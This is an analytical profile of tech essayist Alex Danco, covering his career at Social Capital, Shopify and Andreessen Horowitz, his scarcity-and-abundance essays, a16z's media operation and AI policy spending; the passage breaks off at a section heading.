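# Alex Danco: career, newsletter and writing on AI

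## From neuroscience to Social Capital, Shopify and Andreessen Horowitz

Alex Danco is a technology essayist who lives in Toronto and is Editor-at-Large at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an American venture capital firm. Before joining a16z in 2025, he spent a little over three years at Social Capital, another venture capital firm, and five at Shopify, a Canadian company whose software runs online shops. Most of his readers know him from his newsletter about technology, finance and culture, which has had several names and had more than 30,000 subscribers when he joined a16z.

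Readers interested in AI are likely to come across Danco through his employer, a16z, which hired him to oversee its writing. His own recent essays are about how AI affects jobs and culture. The firm lists AI among its investment fields on its website, and it also tries to influence the rules that AI companies work under. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) reported that a16z was spending tens of millions of dollars on AI policy, had helped launch a $100 million super PAC (an American political fund that may spend without limit on elections), and had successfully pushed for an executive order aimed at state AI laws. The article is an attack on the firm and focuses on 18 investments that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, considers its most notorious, so it is a poor guide to the typical a16z company.

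Danco himself is the source for most of the dates in his career. He announced his job changes on his personal website, usually on the same day or the day before. The main sources for the years before 2015 are one-line summaries that he or his employer wrote much later. His titles at Shopify and a16z are better documented because the companies published them.

### Education and early jobs

Danco earned a bachelor's degree in physiology and a master's in neuroscience at McGill University in Montreal, according to a16z's biography page, *Alex Danco*, which also includes the remark that he "wasn't cut out for academia". The investor Howard Lindzon, who interviewed him for a podcast after Danco joined Shopify, adds that he left graduate school to start a startup.

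Danco has also been a touring musician. He mentioned this when he announced his move to a16z, in a list of former vocations that included "founder" and "venture associate", and a16z repeats it. Neither source gives dates or names the band or the company he founded.

Danco's earliest job with a known date was at Sharethebus, a Montreal startup that organized shared bus trips. When he left in December 2015, he wrote that he had worked there for the past year, so his own company presumably came before that. He was already blogging, which he says he began in his early twenties. Lindzon credits one post, "Dropbox: The First Dead Decacorn", with starting Danco's reputation in technology circles (a decacorn is a startup valued at $10 billion or more).

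### Social Capital, 2015 to 2019

In a short post titled *Social Capital*, Danco (2015) announced that he "officially" worked for the firm as of that day, December 3. He would stay in Montreal, travel to Palo Alto every other week, and continue helping Sharethebus every week. He left the details of his role at Social Capital for a later post.

Chamath Palihapitiya, a former Facebook executive, ran Social Capital. The first letter in the firm's *Annual Letters* describes a strategy of backing healthcare, education and "frontier technology" businesses while other investors fawned over social networks and photo-sharing apps. According to the letter, many of these companies could not raise money from other institutions until Social Capital invested. A letter to a fund's backers is partly an advertisement, but the emphasis on hard problems matches what Danco worked on.

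His title, according to both Lindzon and Danco, was associate, ordinarily a junior post in a venture firm. He belonged to a group called the Discover team, and the best glimpse of its work comes from a February 2019 episode of the podcast Invest Like The Best, titled *Scarcity, Abundance and Bubbles*. The host, Patrick O'Shaughnessy, began by asking about Danco's day job, and they went on to discuss a list of the world's hardest problems, how companies got onto the list and how often it changed. The hardest problem the team was looking at was housing, and the two men spent about ten minutes on it, including what an investor could do to fix it. This research was some distance from the ordinary business of picking deals, though Danco also discussed companies that fitted his own way of investing.

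Writing was the other half of the job. David Perell says in *Alex Danco* that Danco worked on the Discover team for years and wrote its weekly newsletter, Snippets. Social Capital hosted Snippets on its website, while Danco's longer essays for the firm appeared on Medium. His personal site went quiet, and when he revived it he said it would be for life updates and fun posts, "not so much work stuff".

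Danco later recalled that in his first months at the firm, he and his colleagues kept debating which technology company would next reach a value of $100 billion and define the era. They often mentioned Uber, Airbnb and Snap, and hoped it would be Slack. He could recall nobody mentioning payments or commerce, apart from one person who named Shopify. Danco was working at Shopify when he told the story.

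Danco left Social Capital on April 15, 2019. In *I, too, am Contrarian*, the post announcing his departure, Danco (2019) said he had no particular new opportunity and would take parental leave and write. The post also reprinted his last Snippets for Social Capital, which made fun of technology investors for treating contrarian opinions as a status symbol.

Danco restarted the newsletter almost immediately on Substack, an email newsletter service, under the headline "Snippets 2.0", and asked readers to suggest a better name. It became *Two Truths and a Take*, which he published roughly weekly through 2019. That year he also worked on a book, *Scarcity in the Software Century*, which some readers supported with paid subscriptions. He later called the newsletter of this period "part of a fishing expedition to find what I wanted to do next".

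### Shopify, 2020 to 2025

Danco (2020) announced in *Shopify*, a post published on April 26, 2020, that he was joining the company and would start the next day. He put his book aside, which he thought would be temporary, and promised to continue the newsletter on a looser schedule.

Shopify sells merchants the software they need to open and run an online store. In an interview he published in December 2020, Danco explained the company by contrasting it with Amazon, which he called "a convenience company". In *Shopify, SPACs and Status*, he argued that Shopify should remove the pointless obstacles a merchant faces, such as setting up a payment processor, and leave the useful ones, such as working out how to land a first sale, which teaches the merchant something. He thought buyers also enjoy some challenge in finding the right thing and coming to trust the person who sells it. He was describing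 his employer's strategy to the public, and it reads that way, but it shows what he thought the company was for.

He started on the Shopify Money team under Kaz Nejatian. According to The Logic, a Canadian business news site, the finance group that Nejatian came to lead in 2019 handled Shopify's payment processing and merchant cash advances. In a cash advance, the lender gives a shop money up front and takes repayment from the shop's later sales. Danco argued that Shopify should be able to fund a business quickly because it already "knows everything about your business". He connected this with "Capital as a Service", an idea he and his colleagues had spent a lot of time on at Social Capital, under which a company's growth would in effect pay for itself in advance.

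The work had some urgency because the pandemic had closed shops in many countries. Danco wrote that the team was bringing its lending product to a new country every week, first the United Kingdom and then Canada. He had not yet spent a day in the office when he wrote this, but the company's announcements also showed that money was a priority that spring. Shopify (2020) put it first in its list of announcements at Reunite, its first broadcast event for merchants, held in May.

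Danco also expected to work on Shopify's membership of Libra, a Facebook-backed plan for a stablecoin (a digital currency designed to hold a steady value). The Block's *E-commerce giant Shopify joins the Libra Association* (2020) had reported Shopify's entry in February. Danco wrote that Libra would "catch a lot of people by surprise", but it never launched.

In October, Danco reviewed his first half-year in the job in *Six lessons from six months at Shopify*. A manager had told him in his first week that he would be useless for six months and should spend them studying the dozen or so senior people who had the final say on important decisions, until he could predict what made them agree to things. Danco admitted that he had not put nearly enough effort into this and did not yet consider himself effective. He had been helping to set up a partnership with Operation HOPE, an American nonprofit,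 which aimed to help start a million Black-owned businesses over ten years. He suspected that some of his help "may just be creating net more meetings for everybody".

Danco's newsletter suffered as his job at Shopify grew. In May 2021 he wrote in *Building the World of Alex Danco's Newsletter* that he was skipping weeks, that subscriptions had roughly leveled off in the low 20,000s, and that the share of recipients who opened an issue had fallen from well over 50 percent to about 35. He attributed some of this to the number of good newsletters that had started since his. Most of his creative effort now went to Shopify, where he planned "to stay a very long time". He renamed the newsletter Dancoland, after a stretch of Antarctic coast named for a distant relative, Émile Danco, who died on a Belgian expedition there. His website later described the newsletter as "mostly dormant".

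Sometime in the following months he moved from lending to blockchain products. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single company controls the record of who owns what. Shopify gives his title in this period as Director of Blockchain and Systems Thinking and says he worked with his own team. Guillaume R. (2022), in *How NFTs are Transforming Shopify and Commerce w/ Alex Danco*, introduced him that June as the company's Head of Blockchain.

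The team's product was token-gated commerce, which lets merchants reserve things such as discounts, limited editions or event tickets for people who own a particular token. The token is usually an NFT, a unique entry on a blockchain that works as a certificate of ownership. A buyer connects a digital wallet to the shop, and the software allows the sale if the wallet contains the token. International Business Times' *Shopify Brings 'Tokengated' Commerce For Merchants* covered the feature in June 2022, when it was still in early-access testing.

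An ordinary loyalty card could do much of this, but Danco and Shopify pointed out that customers own their tokens and can use them in more than one shop. Gucci, for example, offered an exclusive product to people who held tokens from the toy maker Superplastic. Danco also had a commercial argument. New privacy rules and phone settings had made it harder for shops to learn who their customers were, but customers could choose to show a token. He predicted that token-gated commerce would one day power most online stores. Earlier in 2022, he had made the case at length in *Tokengated Commerce*, written with Packy McCormick for McCormick's business newsletter, Not Boring. Danco sent the piece to his own subscribers with an apology for his long absence.

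Danco's last title at Shopify was Director of Product, according to a16z, or Product Director in the notes to Dialectic's *Alex Danco* (2025), a podcast interview of more than three hours from May of that year. It is not clear when he left the blockchain post, and neither source describes his work as director. By the time of the interview he had started writing in public again, and he published a run of new essays while on paternity leave. The interview covered gift-giving as a basis for innovation, AI agents and what AI might do to creative work.

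### Andreessen Horowitz, since 2025

Three months later, Danco announced that he was changing jobs in *I'm joining a16z* (Danco, 2025), which a16z published on August 12, 2025, and which also appeared on his own site. He gave his title as Editor at Large, with responsibility for "the written output of the firm", and said he would work closely with Erik Torenberg, who runs its New Media team. The team publishes the firm's own material and helps its portfolio companies reach the public directly. The next day, Danco discussed the move on TBPN, a technology talk show, and explained why he thought writing still mattered in the age of AI.

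Andreessen Horowitz is much larger and better known than Social Capital. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded it in 2009, and it invests in AI, biology and health, consumer products, crypto, financial technology and several other fields. *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform* (George and Raghuram, 2026) describes its offer to founders as capital, a network and expertise. Publishing is part of that offer, which is why the firm has an editor.

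The announcement came on August 12, but Danco probably started around September 2025, since he wrote in his newsletter in February 2026 that he had joined five months earlier. In August 2026, a16z's website still listed him as a member of the marketing team who had joined as Editor-at-Large. The "About" page on his own website is out of date and still lists Shopify as his employer.

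## Scarcity, abundance and the newsletter that made his name

Most of Danco's early writing develops the idea that when technology makes a scarce thing plentiful, something else becomes scarce. He worked it out in two series of essays at Social Capital, "Emergent Layers" in 2016 and "Understanding Abundance" in February 2017. In 2025 he went back to both to explain how AI was affecting the software business.

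Part of the idea appeared two weeks after he joined the firm. In *Taylor Swift, iOS, and the Access Economy*, Danco (2015) argued that the middle of demand was disappearing. In his example, some people choosing where to live insisted on one exact place and put up with its drawbacks, while others went wherever a job or a girlfriend took them. Fewer people weighed several factors and settled for a reasonable balance.

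### Emergent Layers

"Emergent Layers" built on *The Innovator's Dilemma*, the 1990s book in which the Harvard professor Clayton Christensen set out his theory of disruption. Established companies keep improving their products for their best customers until the products do more than many people need. A newcomer can then offer something simpler and cheaper. The established companies' best customers ignore it at first, but the newcomer can improve it until it takes over the market.

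Danco wanted to know why some new products spread explosively. He summarized both series years later in *Scarcity and Abundance in 2025* (Danco, 2025). He wrote that people rush to a new technology when existing products give them too much in some ways and too little in others, so that the new product is both cheaper and better. This happens when a resource such as computing power or network connections suddenly becomes cheap. Products built on that resource tend to do one thing well, and customers only have to say yes or no instead of comparing long lists of features.

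One company usually controls whatever is still scarce and makes a fortune. Danco was more interested in what everyone else did with the cheap resource. When Google was the dominant company, for example, he thought the most important activity was in search advertising, which travel sites and online shops wanted in almost unlimited amounts. Older companies stayed profitable for a long time, but they added the new technology to products that already did too much.

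In *Two theories; one of them good*, an article on disruption in the business newsletter Every, the reviewer recalled that Danco's series "blew my mind" in 2016. He also praised a 2015 post in which Danco argued that Apple avoids disruption by raising its customers' expectations, an idea Danco later dismissed as a platitude. The reviewer was less impressed by another post, in which Danco argued that whole ecosystems of companies disrupt industries. For example, the iPhone was a better version of existing smartphones, but together with apps like Instagram it also undercut camera makers. The reviewer agreed but noted that Christensen had already described this as a "value network".

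### Understanding Abundance

The second series begins with friction, meaning anything that makes a product hard to make, find or deliver. In *Understanding Abundance*, Danco (2017) described capitalism as fairly simple when friction is high, with companies making money by giving customers access to something scarce. Software then removed much of the friction of carrying out instructions, because a program can repeat them endlessly, and the internet removed much of the friction of distance.

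Once buying is easy, customers try more things and decide faster. This encourages companies to specialize, and Danco expected them to split into two types. "Pointy" businesses are small and distinctive and need little capital. "Utility" businesses are enormous and supply what the pointy ones run on, as Amazon's cloud computing arm does. Specialized products increase demand for the utilities, and better utilities make it easier to launch specialized products. Customers then have more choice, and the cycle starts again. Danco compared the pointy businesses to the small family firms that flourished in early 20th-century America once water, electricity and roads were available to everyone.

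But the companies' rivals have the same advantages. Danco called the result a Red Queen race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. A company that controls something scarce can invest for the long run because it expects to keep the returns. A company without that protection has to improve constantly just to keep its customers, who get most of the benefit.

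But scarcity does not disappear. In *Understanding Abundance, Part 4*, Danco (2017) wrote that friction "tends to reappear elsewhere", and suggested looking for it in trust, security, tightly integrated products, distinctive brands and land. He later called the problems that come from having too much of something "positional scarcity". In *Positional Scarcity*, Danco (2019) divided it into curation (help with choosing), prestige (standing out) and access (reaching people through the crowd). He called the overlap of curation and prestige "legitimacy". Consulting firms like McKinsey sell it to executives who want someone respected to approve their choice.

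Danco illustrated these steps with local newspapers, among other examples. A paper that had all the readers in a town could charge advertisers a toll, like the only bridge across a river. The internet then made it cheap to publish and to reach readers anywhere. As publishers multiplied and competed for the same attention, places in front of the reader became scarce, and Google and Facebook controlled them. Danco wrote that publishers had to do whatever Facebook's feed algorithm required, and that Google was filling its results with so many ads that companies had to pay to be found under their own names. He called this combination of access and curation "extortion".

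### AI in the early essays

Part 3 of "Understanding Abundance", titled "The Next Big Thing", was about what would follow software, the internet and mobile phones. Danco expected people to buy fewer objects and more "functions", meaning the jobs they wanted done. Paying for a ride instead of owning a car is one example. He also asked who would build the operating system for this economy.

According to Danco's recap in Part 4, Part 3 had already covered the relationship between functions and AI. He went on to warn that "AI-powered abundance" might come soon. He thought investors could lose sight of what was scarce and talk themselves into a bubble. He has since recalled that the 2017 series also described independent software agents keeping their records on blockchains, and that quite a few readers told him it was word salad.

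Two years later, Danco (2019) was more specific about the economics of AI in the first of his *Ten Predictions for the 2020s*. He wrote that AI needed so much computing power and data that business software would become less profitable and market leaders would have a much larger advantage. He predicted that investors would invest heavily in companies serving single industries, each trying to outspend its rivals, and that the survivor in each industry would be "some overcapitalized monster". He credited part of the argument to Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, which Danco joined almost six years later.

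### The independent newsletter

In its first year, the newsletter Danco started after leaving Social Capital focused on startups and their business models. He then became more interested in how people in the technology industry behave toward one another. In *Social Capital in Silicon Valley*, Danco (2020) argued that the region's lasting advantage was social capital, meaning the trust, relationships and shared norms that get a newcomer taken seriously. He admitted he had been wrong to expect high costs to drive founders elsewhere.

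His more original claim was that this works best when nobody knows exactly where they rank. If ten friends learned their precise order of status, those at the bottom would feel like impostors and those at the top would want to leave. He called this uncertainty "Social Fog of War" and found it even in startup finance, where founders often raise their first money without setting an exact value for the company. He worried about private group chats and lists of the "best" people because they made status explicit. His evidence is mostly his own observation and *War and Peace*. He also says that people in Silicon Valley ignore newcomers who seem too different from themselves, which limits the openness he describes.

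Two weeks later he published *Debt is Coming* (Danco, 2020), in which he predicted that technology startups, which had raised money almost entirely by selling shares, would begin to borrow. He drew on the economist Carlota Perez, who argues that speculative investors fund the early, uncertain years of a technology and more ordinary finance takes over once people understand how it makes money. Danco thought subscription software had reached that point. A software company spends heavily to win customers, but the payments from a large group of them are then fairly predictable. The company could sell investors a claim on part of that income (securitization) and use the money to win the next group, without giving up more of its shares.

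Danco also suggested that many startups may fail because they sell shares, reversing the usual argument that startups should sell shares because most of them fail. Each time a company raises money at a higher valuation, fewer outcomes count as success, so a business that could have done well at a modest size becomes a disappointment.

Danco said that summer, in *It's Not Debt, It's Better* (Danco, 2020), that the essay had become the most widely read thing he had written. It was also well timed, as Pipe, a startup that finances companies with recurring revenue, launched two weeks after it appeared, and Danco joined Shopify's lending team within three months. The law firm Paul Hastings wrote in *Recurring Revenue Is Not EBITDA* (2022) that loans based on recurring revenue rapidly gained market share in 2020 and 2021, and GlobalCapital's *When prodigies appear in markets, heed the warning*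 described growth in securitizing them. But the pandemic had sent investors rushing into technology companies, so this growth is weak evidence for Perez's theory. Danco had also predicted "game over for the old way", but the firm he now works for makes its money that way.

By 2021 he was writing about work inside large organizations. In *World Building*, Danco (2021) claimed that everyone's job is to build a world that other people can use without the builder present. He argued that hard problems usually involve systems held in place by feedback loops. If one part changes, the rest pulls it back, so several people have to change different parts at once. No one can supervise them all, so they need a shared story with a clear purpose and enough detail to act on their own, including who is close to whom, what people trade and what counts as currency. He suggested that the most valuable currency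 at a technology company is engineers' time.

Danco measured success by whether other people retold the story. This is a good test of whether an idea will spread, but people also retell false stories. He acknowledged that a more compelling world can stray further from reality, but he left the storyteller to manage that risk.

A few weeks later Danco applied the idea to his own newsletter. He wanted it to help him meet and stay in touch with more people than ordinary networking allowed, and hoped it would become a place where readers would spend time whether he was there or not. He drew a map of it with a Startup Forest, a Swamp of Scenes and a Humanities Mountain Range, and a river of bubbles and manias running through all three. The humanities essays took the most work, and Danco credited them with most of the meaningful relationships the newsletter had brought him. They included his introductions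 to René Girard, the French thinker who argued that people learn what to want by copying each other. Danco planned to write more about Shopify and appear on more podcasts, but the newsletter later went mostly dormant.

### Scarcity and Abundance in 2025

Danco was writing regularly again by February 2025, when he published "Have you ever seen a goth downtown?", a post on creativity after AI (Danco, 2025). On March 27 he returned to his old series in "Scarcity and Abundance in 2025". He thought the series held up well, and that this time reasoning was becoming cheap while Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI models run on, controlled what remained scarce.

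He also kept the idea of a Red Queen race, and said he had never seen one like this. Customers could switch between AI products so easily that even fast-growing companies might not keep their profits. He cited Amjad Masad, who runs the AI coding company Replit and had made a similar point on TBPN. As in the old theory, large companies were adding features few people wanted, such as Apple's custom emoji, while startups made the products people loved. He counted the makers of ChatGPT and Claude among the startups, although they had already raised billions of dollars.

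The main revision concerned software. Companies used to treat their code as capital, an asset they built carefully and expected to earn from for years. AI made code cheap enough to treat more like labor, something a company takes on because it will bring in money now. Danco admitted this was a little flippant, but he thought it explained why the newest companies at Y Combinator, a program for startups, were earning more than any earlier group. He came closest to naming the next scarce resource when he said the real capital was becoming "the big models and the chips", which investors can finance and companies can rent.

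He also predicted that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, would do less for the core work of an average large company than many people hoped. He drew on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that companies exist because some work is easier to coordinate inside an organization than to buy on the market. Danco combined this with the "O-ring" theory, named after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which holds that the weakest step limits the value of a whole chain of work. He reasoned that companies keep the most failure-prone work in-house and make particular people responsible for it. One uncaught mistake by an agent can ruin such a chain.

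He was more optimistic about agents working between companies, in areas such as trade, payments and insurance, where people already expect surprises and have defenses against them. Agents there could use blockchains for their shared records. Danco had led Shopify's blockchain work and had an old theory to vindicate, which may have made blockchains look more necessary to him than they are. Ordinary databases and payment systems can do much of the same job. His doubts about agents inside companies also depend on how often the agents make mistakes that nobody catches, and that rate can change quickly.

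### Could the theory be wrong?

A theory of this kind can explain almost any outcome afterwards, because something is always scarce. If newspapers had prospered online, Danco could have said that abundant information had made trusted local reporters scarce, and trust was on his 2017 list. The theory can also be applied to almost anything. In *bonus content*, a newsletter piece, Danco advised readers to start by asking what is scarce if they want to understand a relationship, an industry or a war. Every's reviewer made a similar criticism of disruption theory, arguing that most new products disrupt some competitors and merely improve on others, so it is hard to know in advance which comparison will matter.

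Danco's two accounts of AI show that the theory can fit different outcomes. In 2019 he expected a Red Queen race to end with one bloated winner in each industry. In 2025 he used the same term for a market in which customers switched so freely that it was hard to pick winners. Both involve exhausting competition, but an investor would need to know which to expect.

Danco offered "Understanding Abundance" as a set of mental models, and it is useful as one. It helps readers notice who controls the bottleneck and consider that a popular product may make little money for its maker.

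He has also made testable forecasts. He predicted, among other things, that during the 2020s nothing would replace the smartphone, ordinary investors would inflate a bubble in biotechnology shares, and the founders of a fashionable startup would vanish with their investors' money. He published a midterm report card on his predictions in early 2025. Most of these predictions have little to do with his theory of scarcity, so they test his judgment more than the theory. His prediction about AI costs is more closely related to the theory, and its record is mixed. By 2025 companies were indeed spending immense sums on data centers, but by his own account customers were keeping most of the benefit.

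The best test may be his claim that agents will create more new value between companies than inside them. He gave no date or measure, but the claim would look weaker if ordinary large companies handed their core work to agents and benefited.

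## Writing for a venture capital firm

Danco is responsible for a16z's writing, including its Substack newsletter, which he took over when he joined in 2025. In February 2026, he told his own subscribers in *Infinite Jest belongs in the techno-optimist canon* that a16z's newsletter now came out daily. His side project at the newsletter was a Culture section for guest essays, criticism and book recommendations, the kind of writing he most enjoys.

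He still writes as well as edits. In the first two weeks of November 2025, a16z published essays on AI, weekly charts and a reading list from its founders and partners. It also published an economics essay by Danco and a piece he co-wrote about Gamma, which makes presentation software.

Erik Torenberg, who leads the New Media team, is also a general partner at a16z who both invests and runs its marketing, according to *a16z's New Media Playbook* (Torenberg, Horowitz and Andreessen, 2026). The person in charge of the firm's publishing therefore has a direct interest in its deals.

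### What the New Media team offers

Danco helped write both of the team's main public statements. The first, *What is New Media?* (Torenberg, Danco and colleagues, 2025), compares a16z to Creative Artists Agency, the talent agency that helped actors and filmmakers build careers on their own terms when a few dozen companies controlled Hollywood. It argues that founders can now bypass newspapers and television in a similar way, and that although anyone can attract attention for a day, few founders know what to do with it.

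The team gives selected companies access to a16z's own audience and introduces them to potential hires. It also runs what it calls a "timeline takeover", in which a video, an interview, an essay and a burst of social media posts all appear on the day a company launches. Agencies used to take three to six months to plan a launch, and the team promises to work much faster. Some of its staff work inside a company for the launch, and a fellowship trains outsiders who may later take jobs at the firm's companies.

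Torenberg and colleagues justified daily publishing with a mistaken calculation. They wrote that a team that improves by 1 percent with each weekly issue will be about 65 percent better after a year, while a team that publishes every working day and improves by 0.2 percent each time will be 165 percent better. Both teams would be about 68 percent better, so the calculation doesn't support daily publishing, though it may still be a good idea.

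By June 2026, a16z was describing the service as "go-direct as a service", meaning that it helps founders speak to the public without relying on journalists. The editorial team helps founders and the firm's own investors develop ideas and turn them into essays, on subjects such as how AI is changing work or why a founder's company exists. The firm can then publish the work to its own audience. It reported a million followers on X, a quarter of a million newsletter subscribers and a million podcast downloads a month. It still arranges press coverage when that helps.

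Most of the evidence that this works comes from satisfied founders, who have good reason to be polite about an investor they may need again. In June, the founder Fredrik Hjelm praised the team's help over "a few weeks", but the version of his testimonial on a16z's *Go-Direct as a Service* page has "a few months". a16z also says launches have brought startups tens of millions of dollars in contracts, but doesn't say which startups or how they would have done without the team.

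### Writing as "power transfer technology"

In the post announcing his move, Danco explained why an investor should bother with writing. He wrote that venture capital is a "power transfer technology" and that good writing works the same way. By power he mainly means legitimacy, the standing that makes other people take a speaker seriously, and a founder with a strange idea and no customers has very little of it.

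His theory begins with the claim that most of the audience for a successful essay never reads it. A small primary audience reads it closely and tells a much larger secondary audience about it, in conversation, in group chats, on podcasts or on social media. He sees the same thing inside companies, where few people read the annual plan but many hear what is in it.

Danco then argues that close reading changes the reader. He takes this idea from *Orality and Literacy* by Walter Ong, a scholar of spoken and written culture, who argued that writing restructures how people think. Readers have to take an argument apart and put it back together, which makes them competent to talk about it. Someone who only hears the argument can usually repeat it, but with less authority. Danco thinks this makes reading more valuable as people spend more time on podcasts and video, even though the advantage is harder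 to see.

The reader then retells the idea and adapts it to whoever is listening. Danco advises writers to aim at a narrow audience and give them the full detail, since those readers will simplify it for others. The writer and the reader both put in work, and both gain legitimacy when the idea spreads.

His favorite example is an essay on the 30-year mortgage by the finance writer Byrne Hobart. It was technical and not meant for a general audience, yet it made Hobart well known. Danco says this happened because people often talk about their mortgages and like to feel competent when they do.

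Founders can use the same effect to win customers, staff and money. In September 2025, on the Infinite Loops podcast episode *Speeches and Spells for the Kings and Priests*, Danco recalled that when he ran his own startup, people ignored him unless he had studied the latest post by an investor such as Paul Graham or Fred Wilson and could talk about it well. Then they would listen for about 45 minutes. He called a venture firm's writing the "free tier" of its service, because a founder can use it without getting an investment.

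He also described the firm as a "legitimacy bank". Successful founders and partners deposit their reputations, and the firm uses them to create legitimacy for newcomers, much as a bank creates loans. Danco stressed that the bank originates legitimacy rather than transferring it, which fits awkwardly with the phrase "power transfer technology". He didn't discuss the equivalent of a bad loan, when the firm lends its reputation to a founder who turns out to be wrong or dishonest.

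Speeches were the other part of his plan. On Infinite Loops, Danco said founders and investors should each give a carefully prepared speech about once a year, with his team's help. He thought many technology companies were doing useful work but the public heard "We hate you", partly because podcasts and tweets make speakers sound self-absorbed. In his view, an audience listening to a speech understands that the speaker is there to serve a purpose. He suggested that the industry's problem was its choice of medium rather than its message, but people may have understood the message and disagreed with it.

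In the same interview, he complained that launch videos had become overproduced and often had little behind them, though he allowed that a video could work if it grew out of a serious speech. Nine months later, his team was advertising launch videos as a new and probably enduring format. That isn't quite a reversal, but launch videos seem to have caught on faster than such speeches.

### Testing the theory

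The theory plausibly explains how essays spread, but it applies to false essays as well as true ones. People can read a clear, detailed and mistaken argument closely, feel competent as a result and share it with their friends. In the mortgage example, a reader could feel competent about mortgages without understanding them.

Danco could reply that close readers are the most likely to notice a mistake, and that they lose standing if they repeat something foolish. This should protect against mistakes in claims that people can check quickly, but much less in forecasts about technology, because someone who repeats a wrong forecast may enjoy years of legitimacy before anyone finds out. When Jim O'Shaughnessy, the host of Infinite Loops, asked him for the best case against his approach, Danco talked about marketers who judge writing by web traffic and referrals, and didn't mention accuracy.

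His evidence is a handful of examples that have other explanations. People may have listened to the young Danco because he cited Paul Graham, who was famous among founders, and not because he had read the post carefully. This is more likely given a16z's June 2026 statement that an essay "stamped with the endorsement" of a firm like itself can change a company's prospects, since an endorsement can have that effect even if nobody reads the essay closely.

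An experiment could separate these effects by having some people read an argument and others hear it, then asking each to explain it to strangers who didn't know where it came from. The researchers would measure how accurate the explanations were and, separately, how much the strangers trusted the speaker. Danco would also need to count the careful essays for narrow audiences that nobody retold.

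Danco's advice that writers aim at a few people and ignore raw reach is also in some tension with the team's sales pitch, which advertises follower counts and promises to take over the timeline. The two are compatible if the publicity brings an essay to the small group that will read it properly, which a16z says is the purpose. But careful readers are harder for a founder to count than views, which are available the next morning.

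### Writing in an age of AI

Danco discussed AI in both of his interviews about the new job. The TBPN interview, *Alex Danco on Speechwriting, Blogging, and Giving Founders Power* (Danco, Hays and Coogan, 2025), also covered the formats he wanted to try, such as launch speeches and deal memos, the documents in which investors explain why they want to back a company.

In September, Danco said on Infinite Loops that publishers and AI companies needed a new bargain and that Cloudflare might help arrange one. Publishers used to let Google copy their pages because Google sent them visitors. AI companies also send programs to read those pages, but their chatbots often answer users directly, so the publishers get nothing back. Cloudflare's computers sit between many websites and their visitors, so it can block these programs. It could also help the two sides negotiate a price.

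Danco imagined an arrangement in which an AI model would assess whether a page contained information new to it and pay more if it did. Writers would earn money by adding something new instead of by publishing constantly or going viral. He compared the model to his primary audience because it would read a specialized piece and pass the idea on to many people.

Danco made clear that this was speculation, and it has the same weakness as the rest of the theory. His example of valuable new information was a gossip site's exclusive story about a celebrity. An invented story would also be new to the model, so paying for novelty would require some check that the information was true.

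A person who reads only an AI model's summary of the essay is in the secondary audience. By Danco's reasoning, they can repeat the idea but have gained little authority from it. AI could therefore spread a writer's ideas further while giving fewer people the benefit Danco cares about most. Those who still read closely might gain even more.

### The firm's interests in AI

Danco says the first purpose of a venture firm's writing should be to give founders power. The firm owns shares in many of those founders' companies, so it gains when they succeed. a16z presents this as a strength and calls its business model one of the most "incentive-aligned" in the world. It is referring to the incentives of founders and investors, so a reader who wants to know whether a product works, or whether a law is a good idea, may need other sources.

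A great deal of a16z's money depends on AI. Horowitz (2026), in *Why Are We Here?*, announced that the firm had raised more than $15 billion, named AI and crypto as the technologies America must win, and said the firm had to push the country's policies "in the right direction". In August 2026, a16z added a $1.1 billion fund for AI chips, data centers and robots, and told hardware founders it was ready to help them with marketing. The firm has already done well from AI. Dotan (2026), in *A16z's Martin Casado*, reported that its infrastructure team was involved with two AI companies, Cursor and OpenRouter, that were acquired four days apart. OpenRouter returned more than 50 times the firm's investment in two years.

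a16z's political campaign began before Danco arrived. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology startups. Two weeks after Danco announced his move, *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported that Leading the Future, a super PAC that a16z helped launch, aimed to defeat candidates who wanted stricter AI rules. By the following summer, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described political funds backed by a16z and OpenAI as trying to block state AI laws and punish the lawmakers who proposed them.

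The campaign went badly. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that a backlash in both parties had made the AI groups change tactics. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans the groups backed lost in November. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) put combined spending by crypto and AI groups at $250 million and found that most of the money in competitive races went to losing candidates. That total covers far more than a16z's own spending on AI.

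In June 2026, the New Media team wrote that some other firms' launches had suspicious engagement numbers and that a16z didn't use such tactics. But Johnston, a critic of the firm, reports that an a16z program put $1 million into Doublespeed, a startup that runs fake social media accounts to make AI-generated advertising look like posts by real people. The investment shows that the firm was willing to profit from such a service, though it doesn't show that the New Media team uses fake accounts.

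### Can the newsletter be independent?

The firm's website carries a disclaimer that posts express the views of individual staff, not those of a16z. The disclaimer is legally useful and may be accurate for an essay about a novel, but it is harder to take literally when it appears under Ben Horowitz's explanation of why the firm raised its money, or under the New Media team's description of its own services. Danco opened his essay on *Infinite Jest* by saying that a16z "is an optimistic firm", and later recommended a book by Horowitz.

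The newsletter mixes independent-looking essays with company business. In November 2025 it ran a guest post by Fei-Fei Li while the team was also helping her startup, World Labs, with a launch. In October 2026, cdixon (2026) used the newsletter to announce, in *a16z Frontier*, that the firm's crypto fund would invest more widely. In spring 2026, even the Culture section carried an invitation to apply for a16z's fellowship, just above Danco's essay.

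This conflict of interest doesn't make the newsletter's arguments wrong. An investor in AI may know more about the subject than a neutral outsider, and readers can check a statistic whoever publishes it. The conflict matters more for the choice of subjects and evidence, which readers can't see. In May 2026, for example, Fortune reported that a16z had dismissed predictions of an AI "job apocalypse" as bad economics. The firm could be right, but it would have had a strong reason to say so even if it were wrong.

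Neither of the New Media team's statements describes protection for an editor who wants to publish something harmful to the firm or its companies. Danco has written such pieces before, including his 2020 forecast that startups would turn to debt. A similar essay in the firm's newsletter, or a strong case for the state AI laws the firm opposes, would be better evidence of independence than the disclaimer.

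## What he argues about AI, jobs and culture

Danco has published two essays at a16z about how AI will change ordinary life. One, from November 2025, is about prices and wages, and the other, from February 2026, is about how people get used to a technology that unsettles them. Both are optimistic, but the economic essay has the stronger argument.

### Why AC repair is a luxury

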